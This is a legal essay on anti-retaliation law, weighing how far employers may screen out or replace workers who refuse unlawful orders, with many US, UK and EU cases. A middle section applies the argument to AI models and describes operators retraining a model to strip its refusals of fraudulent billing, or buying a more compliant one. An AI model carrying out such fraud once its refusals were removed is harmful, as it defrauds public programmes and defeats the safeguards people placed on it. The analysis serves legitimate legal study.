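# Anti-Retaliation Law and the Freedom to Choose Compliant Workers or AI Models

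## What anti-retaliation law forbids, and the argument that hiring gets around it

Anti-retaliation law is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers for doing something the law protects, such as reporting a breach or refusing an unlawful order. Such punishment is called retaliation, and a refusal that an employer may not punish is called a protected refusal. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have such rules, spread across statutes on fraud, discrimination, safety and finance, and American courts have added others. They usually protect workers who already have the job and have already refused or reported something. An employer who wants to avoid refusals can also act earlier, by hiring people who are unlikely to refuse, or can send the work to another firm.

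Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Businesses now give AI systems work that employees used to do. The systems refuse some instructions, but further training can remove the refusals. A legislature might forbid that training for much the same reason it protects a worker who refuses to commit fraud. But the business might then buy a more compliant system from someone else.

### Employment at will and its exceptions

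In the United States, employment is at will by default. An employer may end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid, and the worker may leave on the same terms. According to *The At-Will Presumption*, an overview by the National Conference of State Legislatures, every state except Montana presumes at-will employment unless a contract says otherwise. Union agreements usually do, as do some senior staff's contracts. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, such as poor work, misconduct or economic need.

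American courts developed the rule in the nineteenth century. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, quotes its best-known statement, from the railroad case *Payne v. Western & Atlantic* (1884), that employers may discharge or retain workers "for good cause or for no cause, or even for bad cause". In the same sentence, the court defended the freedom to buy and sell where one pleases, an early pairing of the choice of workers with the choice of trading partners.

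Legislatures have since limited the rule by statute. An employer may not dismiss someone for their race or sex, for union activity or for claiming compensation after an injury at work. Courts have also made exceptions, and *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) describes the three main ones. Some courts enforce an implied contract, for instance where a staff handbook promises that employees will be dismissed only for just cause. A minority of states read a duty of good faith into the employment relationship. The most widespread exception, and the one that matters most for refusals, forbids dismissals that violate a state's public policy.

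That exception began with *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*, a 1959 decision of the California Court of Appeal. Peter Petermann, a union employee, alleged that his superior had told him to give false testimony to a committee of the state legislature. He testified truthfully and was fired the next day. The court accepted that his employment was at will but still allowed his claim to proceed. It reasoned that perjury was already a crime and that the threat of prosecution would often be enough to deter it. But letting employers make a job depend on committing a crime would encourage crime, so the civil law had to deny them that power as well.

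Other states followed slowly. Muhl counted 43 with a public-policy exception in October 2000, and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters counts 42. New York's highest court was among those that declined to adopt the exception, reasoning that such a change was up to the legislature.

The exception can also be narrow. In *Sabine Pilot Service Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand testified that his employer had told him to pump the boat's bilges into the water. He read on a placard on board that this was illegal, confirmed it with the Coast Guard, and refused. He said the company fired him for that; the company said it fired him because he had refused to swab the deck and stand radio watch. The Supreme Court of Texas let him sue, but he had to prove that his refusal to pump the bilges was the only reason he was fired, and the court limited the exception to laws that carry criminal penalties.

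### The elements of a retaliation claim

Many statutes now protect refusals directly. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), a typical example, forbids employers to retaliate against a worker who refuses to take part in something that would break a statute or regulation, even if the violation carries no criminal penalty. Under any of these statutes, the worker generally has to prove a protected act, an adverse action by the employer, and a causal link between the two. The clearest account of these elements comes from discrimination law, in the *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces that law.

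Which acts are protected depends on the law. Discrimination law protects a worker who refuses an order that he reasonably and in good faith believes is unlawful, even if a court later finds that it was lawful. The EEOC gives the example of an employment agency worker who refers Black candidates to a client after his manager tells him not to. Texas looks stricter, because a concurring judge in the deckhand's case wrote that the fact-finder must decide whether the employer actually asked for an illegal act.

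The adverse action is the harmful step the employer takes, such as dismissal or demotion. In discrimination law, the test since a 2006 Supreme Court decision has been whether the step might well deter a reasonable employee from complaining. A transfer to harder, dirtier work at the same pay can meet this test, and so can a 37-day unpaid suspension, even if the employer later pays the lost wages. Leaving someone out of a weekly training lunch that helps their career may also meet it, but leaving them out of one casual lunch does not.

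The causal link is where many claims fail. The employer must have known of the protected act, since nobody can punish a refusal they have not heard of. Beyond that, the required strength of the link varies a good deal. Take a worker who refused an unlawful order and was also often late:

- Under the Texas exception she loses if the lateness was a genuine part of the reason. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the rule in that form in the case of a hotel concierge supervisor who said her employer fired her for refusing to procure prostitutes for a visitor.
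- Under the "but-for" test that governs retaliation claims against private employers in discrimination law, she wins if the employer would have kept her on had she not refused. The refusal need not be the only cause.
- Under the "motivating factor" test that the EEOC applies to federal agencies in some cases, it is enough that the refusal played a part in the decision.

Employers seldom admit a retaliatory motive, so workers rely on circumstantial evidence. It helps their case if the dismissal came soon after the refusal, if the employer's explanation keeps changing, or if the employer blames lateness but kept a colleague who was just as late.

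### The billing clerk

Suppose a clerk at a private clinic prepares its claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Her manager tells her to bill short visits as long ones. She refuses and tells him why.

In the simplest version, the clinic dismisses her for it. The False Claims Act, in *Title 31* of the United States Code, is the main federal law against defrauding the government. It protects any "employee, contractor, or agent" who suffers discharge, demotion, threats or similar treatment because of lawful efforts to stop a violation of the Act. A clerk who wins gets her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

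In *Fabula v. American Medical Response, Inc.* (2017), a case very like the clerk's, the Second Circuit reversed a trial court that had decided a bare refusal was not an "effort to stop" fraud. Paul Fabula was an emergency medical technician for the largest ambulance company in the country. He alleged that supervisors made crews rewrite their patient reports so that Medicare would pay for unnecessary rides, and that he had rewritten many himself. He lost his job after a supervisor pressed the paramedic who had written one of these reports to change it and, when the paramedic refused, turned to Fabula, who had been on the same run. Fabula also refused, although the company told him he could not come back to work otherwise.

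The appeals court held that Fabula's refusal could qualify for protection. It saw only "a hair's-breadth distinction" between complaining to a supervisor that a practice is illegal and telling the supervisor that one will not take part. At that stage the court had to assume Fabula's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether they were.

Part of the judges' reasoning concerned whether someone else could have taken Fabula's place. Only the crew on a given run had the log-in needed to change its report. With the paramedic unwilling, Fabula was the last person who could falsify it, so his refusal could be expected to block that claim. The judges contrasted him with a doctor who refuses to inflate her own bills while her colleagues keep inflating theirs, and they left open whether the Act would protect her. The billing clerk has a strong case if the clinic cannot send the claims without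 her and a less certain one if a colleague can send them, though telling her manager that the practice is illegal would help.

The case is different if the clerk retires and the manager, remembering the trouble, looks for a successor who will not object. He asks applicants how they feel about following instructions and picks the one who seems most compliant. None of the people he turns down has refused him anything, and he has not dismissed or demoted anyone. The elements of retaliation are therefore missing, at least where no applicant has a history of refusing or reporting. Statutes differ on whether they protect an applicant for what she did in an earlier job.

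In a third version, the clerk stays, and the clinic gives the billing to an outside firm that will send whatever the clinic asks. If she keeps her pay and moves to comparable work, she has probably suffered nothing that would deter a reasonable employee, and so has no claim. If the clinic made the change because she refused, and she loses her job because of it, she has been dismissed for refusing, and the Act applies. This may be harder to prove, though, because the clinic will say it wanted to save money, and the EEOC lists downsizing among the legitimate reasons an employer may offer.

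A typical anti-retaliation rule applies to an employer who fires the clerk. It covers outsourcing only if the outsourcing harms her, and it does not cover the choice of a compliant replacement. The inflated claims are illegal in every version, and the government can sue over them no matter who submits them, but the clinic has removed an insider who would have stopped them.

American law has long described the employer's position in these terms. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act in 1937, it wrote that the Act left alone the "normal exercise" of an employer's right to choose and dismiss workers, but that the employer could not use that right as cover for coercing workers over their union.

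### The argument, from workers to models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The developer runs the program on many examples and adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it, called the weights, until it responds as the developer wants. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further. The company that supplies a model is its vendor, and the organisation that uses it in its own business is the operator.

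Models refuse some instructions, partly because vendors train them to. A model's disposition to refuse is how likely it is to refuse a given kind of order, whether or not it has ever received one. The term also applies to people. The clerk had a disposition to refuse fraudulent billing before her manager asked for any. Further training can change a model's disposition by changing its weights. Retraining here means further training that removes refusals.

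The clinic might instead use an AI model to prepare its Medicare claims, and the model might refuse to inflate them. As the operator, the clinic could have the model retrained until it inflates the claims. It could also look for another vendor whose model complies, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. A law based on the rules that protect the clerk could forbid anyone to retrain a model to remove its refusals of unlawful orders. The argument that such a law would fail runs as follows.

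1. Anti-retaliation law restricts how employers may punish a protected refusal, but leaves them free to select workers who are unlikely to refuse.
2. Employers can tell, before they hire, who will comply.
3. Employers can get compliant replacements at a bearable cost.
4. A rule against retraining a model to remove its refusals would leave the operator's choice of model just as free.
5. Operators who buy models can tell which ones will comply, and can get them at a bearable cost, more easily than employers can with people.

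Therefore an operator could avoid the rule by buying another model.

"Avoid" here means that the operator ends up with a model that sends the inflated claims without anyone breaking the rule against retraining. "Bearable cost" includes the wage or subscription fee, the search, the delay while the newcomer learns the work, any loss of skill, and the risk of a lawsuit.

Premise 1 is a claim about existing law. It supports premise 4 only by analogy, because the rule in premise 4 is hypothetical and has no text to read yet. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims about labour markets, and they support premise 5. If employers can screen and replace people, and operators can do the same with models more easily, then operators can do it. If employers turn out to be poor at either task, premise 5 would no longer be enough, because operators could do better than employers and still do badly. The conclusion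 could still be true, but it would need direct evidence about models.

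## Are job applicants protected for what they refused or reported before?

Suppose the billing clerk leaves the clinic that wanted inflated claims and applies for the same job at a second clinic. The manager there hears that she refused an unlawful order and turns her down because of it. He has not dismissed or demoted her, since she never worked for him. If the law still forbids him to reject her for that reason, premise 1 is too broad, because employers would not be free to avoid people who have already shown that they will refuse.

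Under American law, the clerk's protection depends on small differences in wording between statutes, because Congress and the states have written their anti-retaliation rules one statute at a time. Some of these laws mention hiring or applicants. Others protect an "employee", and courts have had to decide whether that word can include someone the employer never hired.

### Laws that reach the hiring decision

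The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects union activity, forbids employers to discourage union membership "by discrimination in regard to hire or tenure of employment". The word "hire" was at issue in a dispute at Phelps Dodge's Copper Queen Mine in Bisbee, Arizona. Workers there went on strike in June 1935, and the Act came into force before the strike ended in August. The company then refused to take back 38 of the strikers because of their union. It also rejected two union men, Curtis and Daugherty, who had left the company before the strike and were applying for work. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, ordered the company to offer jobs and back pay to both men and to nearly all of the 38 strikers. An appeals court upheld the order for the strikers but struck it down for Curtis and Daugherty.

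In *Phelps Dodge Corp. v. NLRB* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that refusing to hire someone solely because of their union affiliation is as unlawful as dismissing them for it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, reasoned that the National Labor Relations Act was meant to prevent industrial conflict by letting workers organise. He saw no reason why discrimination in hiring should threaten industrial peace less than discrimination in dismissal, and a long history of strikes suggested that it did not. Congress had acted against such hiring practices in 1898, after the Pullman railway strike, and more than half the states had passed similar laws.

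Frankfurter called the refusal to hire union men "a dam to self organization at the source of supply", a line the NLRB quoted in *Toering Electric Co* (2007). Workers leave and retire, so an employer who may not dismiss union members but may refuse to hire them will eventually have none. Frankfurter also quoted the Court's 1937 remark about the "normal exercise" of an employer's right to select workers, but he did not think that protecting the right to organise diminished that right.

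The Court also let the Board order the company to hire the two men, even if they had since found equally good jobs, so long as the Board explained why the Act's aims required it. The Act mentions only "reinstatement", which suggests returning someone to a job they once held, but the majority read the word as an example of what the Board could order. According to Crager's note on the case, *Labor Law*, Chief Justice Hughes and Justice Stone agreed that the company had broken the law but thought the Board had no power to make it hire an applicant.

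The Board has since narrowed the protection. In the Toering case, a union sent an electrical contractor the résumés of 18 members, several of them years out of date, as part of a campaign partly intended to raise non-union firms' legal costs. A year earlier, the contractor had offered six members jobs to settle previous charges, and none had turned up. The Board held that the Act protects only applicants who genuinely want the job, and that the official who prosecutes the case must prove that they do. The clerk does want the job, but the Act still would not help her because it protects union activity and other joint action by workers, and she refused on her own.

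Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, is more explicit because it names "applicants for employment" among those it protects from retaliation. *Is There Liability For Retaliation When You Don't Hire That Whistleblower?* (Downes, 2015) explains that an employer therefore cannot lawfully reject a candidate because she complained about a previous employer. But the earlier complaint or refusal must have concerned discrimination. The employment agency worker in the EEOC's example, who referred Black candidates to a client against his manager's instructions, could sue a second agency that rejected him for doing so. Title VII would not protect the billing clerk, because she refused to commit fraud rather than to discriminate.

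Washington State reached the same result through broader wording. Its Law Against Discrimination forbids employers and any "other person" from discriminating against "any person" who has opposed discrimination. Jin Zhu, a mathematics teacher, had sued a school district for race discrimination and settled. He then applied to a different public education body, which did not hire him, and a federal jury found that it had retaliated against him for the lawsuit. When the federal court asked whether state law allowed such a claim, the Washington Supreme Court said that it did, in *Zhu v. North Central Educational Service District No. 171* (2017).

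The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government jobs, protected disclosures "by an employee or applicant", but it was unclear whether that included someone who was neither at the time of the disclosure. In August 2012, Mark Abernathy, an Army contractor, told the Army's Inspector General that he believed officials had bought video equipment with funds meant for overseas operations. He also applied for a job with the Army, and the official responsible for choosing a candidate was one of the people he had reported. By Abernathy's account, that official told him in September that he would not be selected because he had become "too confrontational". An administrative judge dismissed his case because he had been neither an employee nor an applicant when he made his report.

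The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals, overturned that ruling in *Abernathy v. Department of the Army* (2022). It held that the Act covers anyone who makes a disclosure at any time before applying for a federal job. By then Congress had amended the statute to provide the same protection.

Applicants also have less to prove under the Act than under most of the laws in the previous section. Abernathy needs to prove only that his report was one factor in the rejection. The Army must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have rejected him anyway. The Board sent the case back for a decision on those questions, ten years after the events.

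Abernathy's case and the amendment both concern reports. A separate paragraph of the same statute protects employees and applicants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but Congress added no matching clause about refusals in an earlier job. A person who refused such an order but reported nothing would have a good but uncertain argument from Abernathy's case.

### Laws that protect an "employee"

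The False Claims Act protected the clerk at her first clinic but probably does not protect her at the second, because of a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

Gary Vander Boegh, the applicant in *Vander Boegh v. EnergySolutions, Inc.* (2014), had managed the landfill at a government uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, since 1992 and had reported environmental violations there. Both sides agreed that the law protected those reports. In 2005 the Department of Energy gave the contract for the site to a new company, which brought in EnergySolutions to handle the waste. Vander Boegh applied to stay on as landfill manager, but EnergySolutions hired someone else, and he alleged that his reports were the reason. If his existing employer had dismissed him for those reports, he would have had an ordinary retaliation claim.

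The court held that Vander Boegh could not sue, so it never decided why EnergySolutions had rejected him. It focused mainly on the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects whistleblowers in the nuclear industry. The Act covers "any employee" but does not define "employee". The judges consulted dictionaries, which describe an employee as someone who works for another, and Vander Boegh had never worked for EnergySolutions. They also noted that the same section uses "applicant" for companies seeking a nuclear licence. They reasoned that Congress would have mentioned job applicants too if it had wanted to protect them.

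The False Claims Act is slightly broader. In 2009 Congress extended its protection beyond employees to contractors and agents, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *Sixth Circuit Finds Job Applicants Not Covered By FCA Whistleblower Retaliation Provisions* (2014). The Sixth Circuit still concluded that the Act requires a relationship like employment, which a rejected applicant does not have, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Applicant Can't Sue for Rejection Based on Whistleblowing*.

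Employers' lawyers immediately saw that this was useful. Mintz's *Sixth Circuit Decision Confirms Employers May Lawfully Choose* (2014) describes health care companies that had felt helpless to "weed out serial whistleblowers" when hiring.

In *Sixth Circuit Rules that Job Applicants not Covered by Whistleblower Statutes*, the Employment Law Group, which represents whistleblowers, objected that the Labor Department had long counted applicants as employees under the nuclear statute, because a narrower reading would discourage people from reporting safety defects. At least three other appeals courts had accepted or assumed the same thing. The firm thought other courts were unlikely to follow the Sixth Circuit.

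Part of that objection relied on *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The argument about safety reports remains, but judges now have to find it persuasive without deferring to the agency. It was also always weaker for the False Claims Act, since Vander Boegh had to rely on the Labor Department's reading of a different law.

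The same appeals court has been more generous to whistleblowers suing a former employer. David Felten, a doctor, accused Beaumont Hospital in Michigan of paying other doctors for patient referrals. He alleged that the hospital fired him and then maligned him to other institutions, including almost forty where he had applied for work. In *United States ex rel. Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021), two of the three judges held that the False Claims Act covers retaliation by a former employer after the job has ended. Otherwise, they reasoned, an employer could freely threaten and harass a whistleblower as long as it fired him first. Judge Griffin, who had written the opinion against Vander Boegh, dissented. The Tenth Circuit had decided the opposite in 2018.

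The majority left the earlier ruling standing, pointing out that Felten had once worked for the hospital, while an applicant has never worked for the company that rejects him. Under the two decisions, the clerk's old clinic risks a lawsuit if it maligns her to the second clinic. But if the second manager learns about her refusal some other way, he can reject her for it without breaking the Act.

An accountant who reported fraud at a listed company might be better protected when applying for jobs under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act's wording is almost the same, and it also protects an "employee" from discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment. But the Labor Department, which handles complaints under the Act, defines an employee in its regulations to include "an individual applying to work" for a covered company. A company could ask a court to disregard that definition,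 since judges no longer have to defer to it and the Sixth Circuit has already found that the word "employee" has a plain meaning.

Courts have had the same argument over the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage and overtime law. Natalie Dellinger sued her former employer, CACI, under the Act in July 2009. The next month, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) offered her a job, provided she passed a drug test and transferred her security clearance. The clearance form asked about pending lawsuits, and she listed the one against CACI. Several days later, SAIC withdrew the offer, according to *4th Circuit Examines FLSA's Anti-Retaliation Provision*.

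In *Dellinger v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2011), the Fourth Circuit rejected Dellinger's claim by two votes to one. The Overtime Law Blog's *Job Applicant Lacked Standing Under § 215 for Retaliation Against Prospective Employer* reprints long passages from both sides. The Act forbids "any person" to retaliate against an employee, but the majority held that a worker may sue only her own employer, past or present. They reasoned that the anti-retaliation rule was meant to let workers claim proper pay from their employers without fear. They also worried that anyone who had once sued an employer could then sue every company that later turned her down. They had some sympathy for Dellinger but thought the Act's wording required this result.

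Judge King, dissenting in *Dellinger v. Science Applications International Corp.*, thought the Act's wording allowed Dellinger's claim. SAIC was an employer, and Dellinger had been an employee when CACI allegedly underpaid her. In his view, nothing in the Act required her to be SAIC's employee. He relied heavily on *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the Supreme Court had read "employees" in Title VII to include former employees. He also pointed out that the Act lets courts order "employment" as well as "reinstatement".

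That last point is hard to answer, because courts would have little need for a separate power to order employment if everyone who sued had already worked for the defendant. In Phelps Dodge, the Supreme Court had allowed the Board to order hiring under a statute that mentioned only reinstatement. But the majority had a fair reply to the comparison with labour law, because the National Labor Relations Act provides that "employee" is not limited to the employees of a particular employer, and the wage law has no such sentence.

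The outcome depended on what Dellinger had complained about. Mintz's *Retaliation Against Applicant Who Sued Former Employer Does Not Violate FLSA* (2011) notes that she would probably have had a claim against SAIC under Title VII if she had accused CACI of discrimination.

### State claims for refusal to hire

An applicant whom no federal statute covers might try to use the public-policy exception, but courts have mostly limited it to dismissals. In *Williams v. Sacramento River Cats Baseball Club* (2019), the California Court of Appeal, which had created the exception in Petermann's case, declined to extend it to hiring. The court reasoned that the claim depends on an existing employment relationship, which a rejected applicant doesn't have. The Tenth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about Oklahoma law in *Sanchez v. Philip Morris* (1993). On this view, Petermann could not have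 sued another employer for turning him down because he had refused to lie.

In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects refusals of illegal orders, also forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for something she refused or reported in a former job. Section 98.6 bans discrimination against applicants for conduct that the Code's whistleblower provisions protect. The billing clerk would therefore have a much better claim under California law than under federal law.

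### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from being dismissed or otherwise harmed for reporting wrongdoing. It does not generally protect outside applicants, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). Sullivan had applied unsuccessfully for two finance jobs at the council. She then complained about her interviews and also alleged financial irregularities at a charitable trust connected with one of the interviewers. She claimed that the council had refused to let her take the complaint further because of her allegations.

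Sullivan argued that leaving applicants out of the Act was discrimination that breached her human rights, in particular her freedom of expression. The court disagreed, holding that an outside applicant is not in a comparable position to someone already at work, and that the difference in treatment was justified in any case. Sullivan made her allegations after the interviews, about people she met while applying. Someone whom an employer rejects over a report in an earlier job faces the same obstacle, because he is not that employer's worker either.

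The National Health Service (NHS) is an exception. Since 2018, regulations have forbidden NHS employers to discriminate against an applicant because the applicant appears to have blown the whistle. This applies even if the employer is mistaken, for example because it confused the applicant with someone else. A 2015 review by the barrister Robert Francis had described NHS staff who raised concerns and then struggled to find another job in the service. The NHS is treated differently for a practical reason, which is that a nurse whom NHS hospitals avoid has few other places to work.

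British discrimination and union laws also protect applicants. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to reject someone because she complained of discrimination, much as Title VII does. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 forbids them to refuse someone a job because of union membership. Regulations made in 2010 ban blacklists of union members and activists that employers use to discriminate in hiring. If an applicant shows facts suggesting that an employer used such a list, the employer must prove that it did not. The regulations would not cover a list of people who had refused to falsify invoices unless it also recorded their union membership or activities.

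Recent reform has not changed the position of most applicants. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, reports of sexual harassment have qualified for whistleblower protection since April 2026. That change widened the range of protected reports but did not extend protection to outside applicants. The Act also gave ministers power to extend the blacklisting rules to lists not originally compiled to discriminate.

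The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers applicants only when they report a breach they learned about during recruitment or other pre-contract negotiations. It also covers people who report something they learned in a job they have since left. Its list of banned retaliation includes blacklisting, defined as a formal or informal agreement across a sector or industry that may keep the person from finding work there. The directive does not mention an employer who, acting alone, rejects an applicant over a report she made elsewhere.

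### Having a claim and being able to prove it

The table gives the position of an applicant whom an employer rejects because of something she did in an earlier job.

| Law | Does it cover her? | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Yes, for union activity | Phelps Dodge; NLRB |
| Title VII | Yes, for opposing discrimination | Wording of the Act |
| Washington Law Against Discrimination | Yes, for opposing discrimination | *Zhu* |
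| Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, for reports, in federal jobs | Merit Systems Protection Board |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, for reports of fraud | Labor Department regulations |
| False Claims Act | No, in the Sixth Circuit | Vander Boegh |
| Fair Labor Standards Act | No, in the Fourth Circuit | Dellinger |
| State public-policy claims | Mostly no | *Williams*; *Sanchez* |
| UK whistleblowing law | No, except in the NHS | *Sullivan*; 2018 regulations |
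| UK union law | Yes, for union membership and blacklisted activity | 1992 Act; 2010 regulations |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only blacklisting by agreement is named | Text of the Directive |

Premise 1 is therefore too broad. Several laws forbid employers to reject an applicant because of what she has already refused or reported, but they mostly concern discrimination, unions and particular kinds of employer. None of them requires employers in general to ignore an applicant's record of refusing unlawful orders, and under the law most relevant to the clerk's refusal, the second clinic is free to reject her.

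Even where the law protects an applicant, she can seldom use it. She usually lacks the circumstantial evidence that a dismissed worker can gather on the job. She does not know who else applied or what the employer heard about her. American employers generally do not have to explain a rejection, although they must notify her if they reject her because of a report from a background-check company. If they do give a reason, they can easily say that someone else had more experience.

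The applicants who reached court tended to have unusually good evidence. Dellinger lost her offer days after disclosing her lawsuit. Abernathy says the man he had reported called him too confrontational. Vander Boegh had held the job for more than a decade and could see that someone else now had it.

The Consulting Association, which ran Britain's best-known blacklist, kept files on more than 3,000 construction workers. Over 40 companies used it to check the names of job applicants. Some of the files recorded that a worker had raised concerns about safety. Many of the workers had suspected for years that a list existed, but they could not prove it until the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, seized the files in 2009.

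## Choosing people who are unlikely to refuse

Suppose the first clinic advertises the billing clerk's old job. One applicant has just finished her training and has never refused an order or reported anyone. At the interview, she mentions that she was taught to check every code against the doctor's notes. The manager turns her down because he expects her to refuse to inflate claims.

He has rejected her because she is likely to refuse. Unlike Dellinger, who had sued, and Vander Boegh, who had made reports, she has not done anything yet, and most anti-retaliation rules require an act. Title VII, as quoted by the Association of Corporate Counsel, forbids an employer to discriminate against an applicant "because he has opposed" a discriminatory practice or "has made a charge". The False Claims Act covers "lawful acts done" by the worker.

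There are practical reasons to require an act. A court can establish when a worker refused and who knew about it, but a worker's disposition to refuse may be only a manager's guess. Dismissing someone for refusing also frightens the colleagues who see it, whereas an applicant rejected as too scrupulous usually never learns why. But if clinics hire only clerks who will inflate claims, the law eventually has nobody left to protect. Frankfurter made this point about union men in the Phelps Dodge case.

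### Punishing someone before they act

A few American decisions protect people who had not yet done anything the law protects. Theresa Neuschafer was a nurse in Baltimore for Parexel, a company that runs studies for drug makers. In July 2006, a South African colleague falsely told her that he had come back to the company at higher pay. He also said his wife would get a raise because a South African manager would look after them. Neuschafer repeated this to her supervisor and said the whole unit should quit and come back with a raise. Managers asked her whether she had told anyone else, and she said she had not. The company fired her six days later.

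The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay. Parexel International fired Theresa Neuschafer to stop her from discussing pay. An administrative judge called the firing a pre-emptive strike but ruled it lawful because she had not yet acted together with other employees. In *Parexel International, LLC and Theresa Neuschafer* (2011), the National Labor Relations Board reversed him. It assumed that she had done nothing protected and held that the firing was unlawful anyway. Employers may not ban discussion of wages, even if nobody has broken the rule, and may not threaten to fire an employee for it. The Board reasoned that an employer could not escape these limits by firing an employee without threatening her first.

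Parexel appealed, but the parties settled with a mediator's help, so the appeals court never ruled on the Board's theory. According to the NLRB, Neuschafer received about $250,000 and declined to return. A review of the law professor Michael Duff's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that he approved of the outcome but questioned how the Board had used its earlier decisions.

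Discrimination law has a similar precedent in the Tenth Circuit's *Sauers v. Salt Lake County* (1993). Debra Sauers, a secretary in the county attorney's office, alleged that the county attorney had sexually harassed her. He moved her to another office against her wishes before she had complained. In a taped conversation with another secretary, he had seemed worried that someone would file charges against him. The court held that Title VII's ban on retaliation covers acting against an employee because she is about to oppose discrimination, as well as acting against her after she has done so.

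Sauers still lost. The county had evidence that another supervisor had wanted to move her weeks earlier because he was dissatisfied with her work, and that the other office had a backlog. The appeals court saw no clear error in the trial judge's decision to accept those reasons. Her salary stayed the same. According to Zuckerman Law's *What is anticipatory retaliation?*, the Seventh Circuit has also treated a threat to fire an employee if she sues as anticipatory retaliation.

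The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heffernan v. City of Paterson, New Jersey* (2016) concerned an employer that was mistaken about what an employee had done. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective, picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother during a mayoral election. Other officers saw him holding it and talking to the challenger's staff. The next day his supervisors, whom the incumbent mayor had appointed, demoted him to patrol officer for his "overt involvement" in the campaign. Two lower courts rejected his claim because he had not been involved in the campaign and so had not exercised the right he accused the city of violating.

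The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to two. Justice Breyer reasoned that the First Amendment restricts what the government does, so the claim depended on the government's reason for demoting Heffernan. He added that the demotion would discourage Heffernan's colleagues from political activity whether or not the supervisors had their facts right. Breyer did not expect the rule to burden employers much, because an employee must still prove an improper motive, which is harder when he has not engaged in protected conduct himself. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the supervisors had instead been applying a neutral ban on campaigning by police officers.

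Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the statute Heffernan sued under compensates only people whose rights an official has violated, not people whose rights an official tried and failed to violate. This objection applies to pre-emptive retaliation generally, because an employer who acts early enough prevents the protected act.

### Whether the reasoning extends to applicants

Heffernan's supervisors believed he had already campaigned, so the case did not involve a prediction of what he would do. The NHS hiring regulations similarly protect job applicants who only appear to have blown the whistle. Neither rule would help the newly trained clerk, because her interviewer knows that she has never reported or refused anything.

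Labour law comes closest to protecting an applicant like her. In the Parexel decision, the NLRB cited its 1997 ruling in *Koronis Parts* that an employer had broken the law by refusing to keep or hire a woman because it suspected that she "likely would become a supporter of the Union".

Title VII might reach as far, because it names applicants and the Tenth Circuit has held that it covers pre-emptive retaliation. An applicant could argue that a manager broke the law by rejecting her because he expected her to complain about discrimination. But the Tenth Circuit never explained how its holding fits the words "has opposed", and a stricter court could rely on those words to reject her claim. The county attorney also feared a particular complaint about things he had allegedly already done, and Neuschafer had alarmed her managers with a particular conversation. A manager who merely finds an applicant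 too careful may have no such incident in mind, and the applicant would struggle to prove what he was thinking.

The newly trained clerk has a weaker argument under the False Claims Act. She has done no "lawful acts" to stop fraud, and in the Sixth Circuit the Act would not protect her as an applicant even if she had. If she applied to a public hospital instead, she could try a First Amendment claim. But the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their job, which probably includes telling a manager that a bill is wrong.

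These differences come partly from how each law defines the violation. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees in the exercise of their rights, and an employer can do that before anyone has exercised them. The usual retaliation clause instead forbids harming someone because of what she has done. To protect scrupulous applicants, a legislature would therefore have to both add the word "applicant" to such a clause and forbid employers to select people in order to prevent protected refusals.

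### Refusing lawful work and refusing to break the law

An employer may have a good reason to reject someone who will refuse part of the job. In *Grimmark v. Sweden* (European Court of Human Rights, 2020), Ellinor Grimmark, a nurse training as a midwife, told three women's clinics that her religious faith prevented her from helping with abortions. The first told her she was no longer welcome for a summer job. The second told her it could make no exception, even though midwives were in short supply. By her account, the third offered her a job and withdrew the offer after a local newspaper reported on her case. She had not refused any task at work, but the clinics knew what she would refuse because she had told them.

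The Swedish courts ruled against her, and three judges of the European Court of Human Rights rejected her application as manifestly ill-founded. They accepted that refusing to assist with abortions was a protected expression of her religion and that the clinics had interfered with it, but they found the interference justified. Sweden must ensure that women can get abortions, and Swedish employers may require staff to carry out all the duties of a post. Grimmark had chosen to become a midwife, had applied for these jobs knowing what they involved, and had been able to keep working as a nurse. Barke (2020) called this decision and a parallel one, *Steen v. Sweden*, groundbreaking.

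This reasoning depends on the work being lawful and part of the job, and inflating claims is neither. A clerk who applies for a billing job has not agreed to commit fraud, and no valid contract could require her to. If a court asked the clinic to justify rejecting her, the clinic could not give the answer the Swedish hospitals gave.

The Swedish hospitals had to justify themselves because European human rights law protects religious belief. But a private American clinic generally doesn't have to justify preferring a less scrupulous clerk, unless a particular statute protects the one it passes over.

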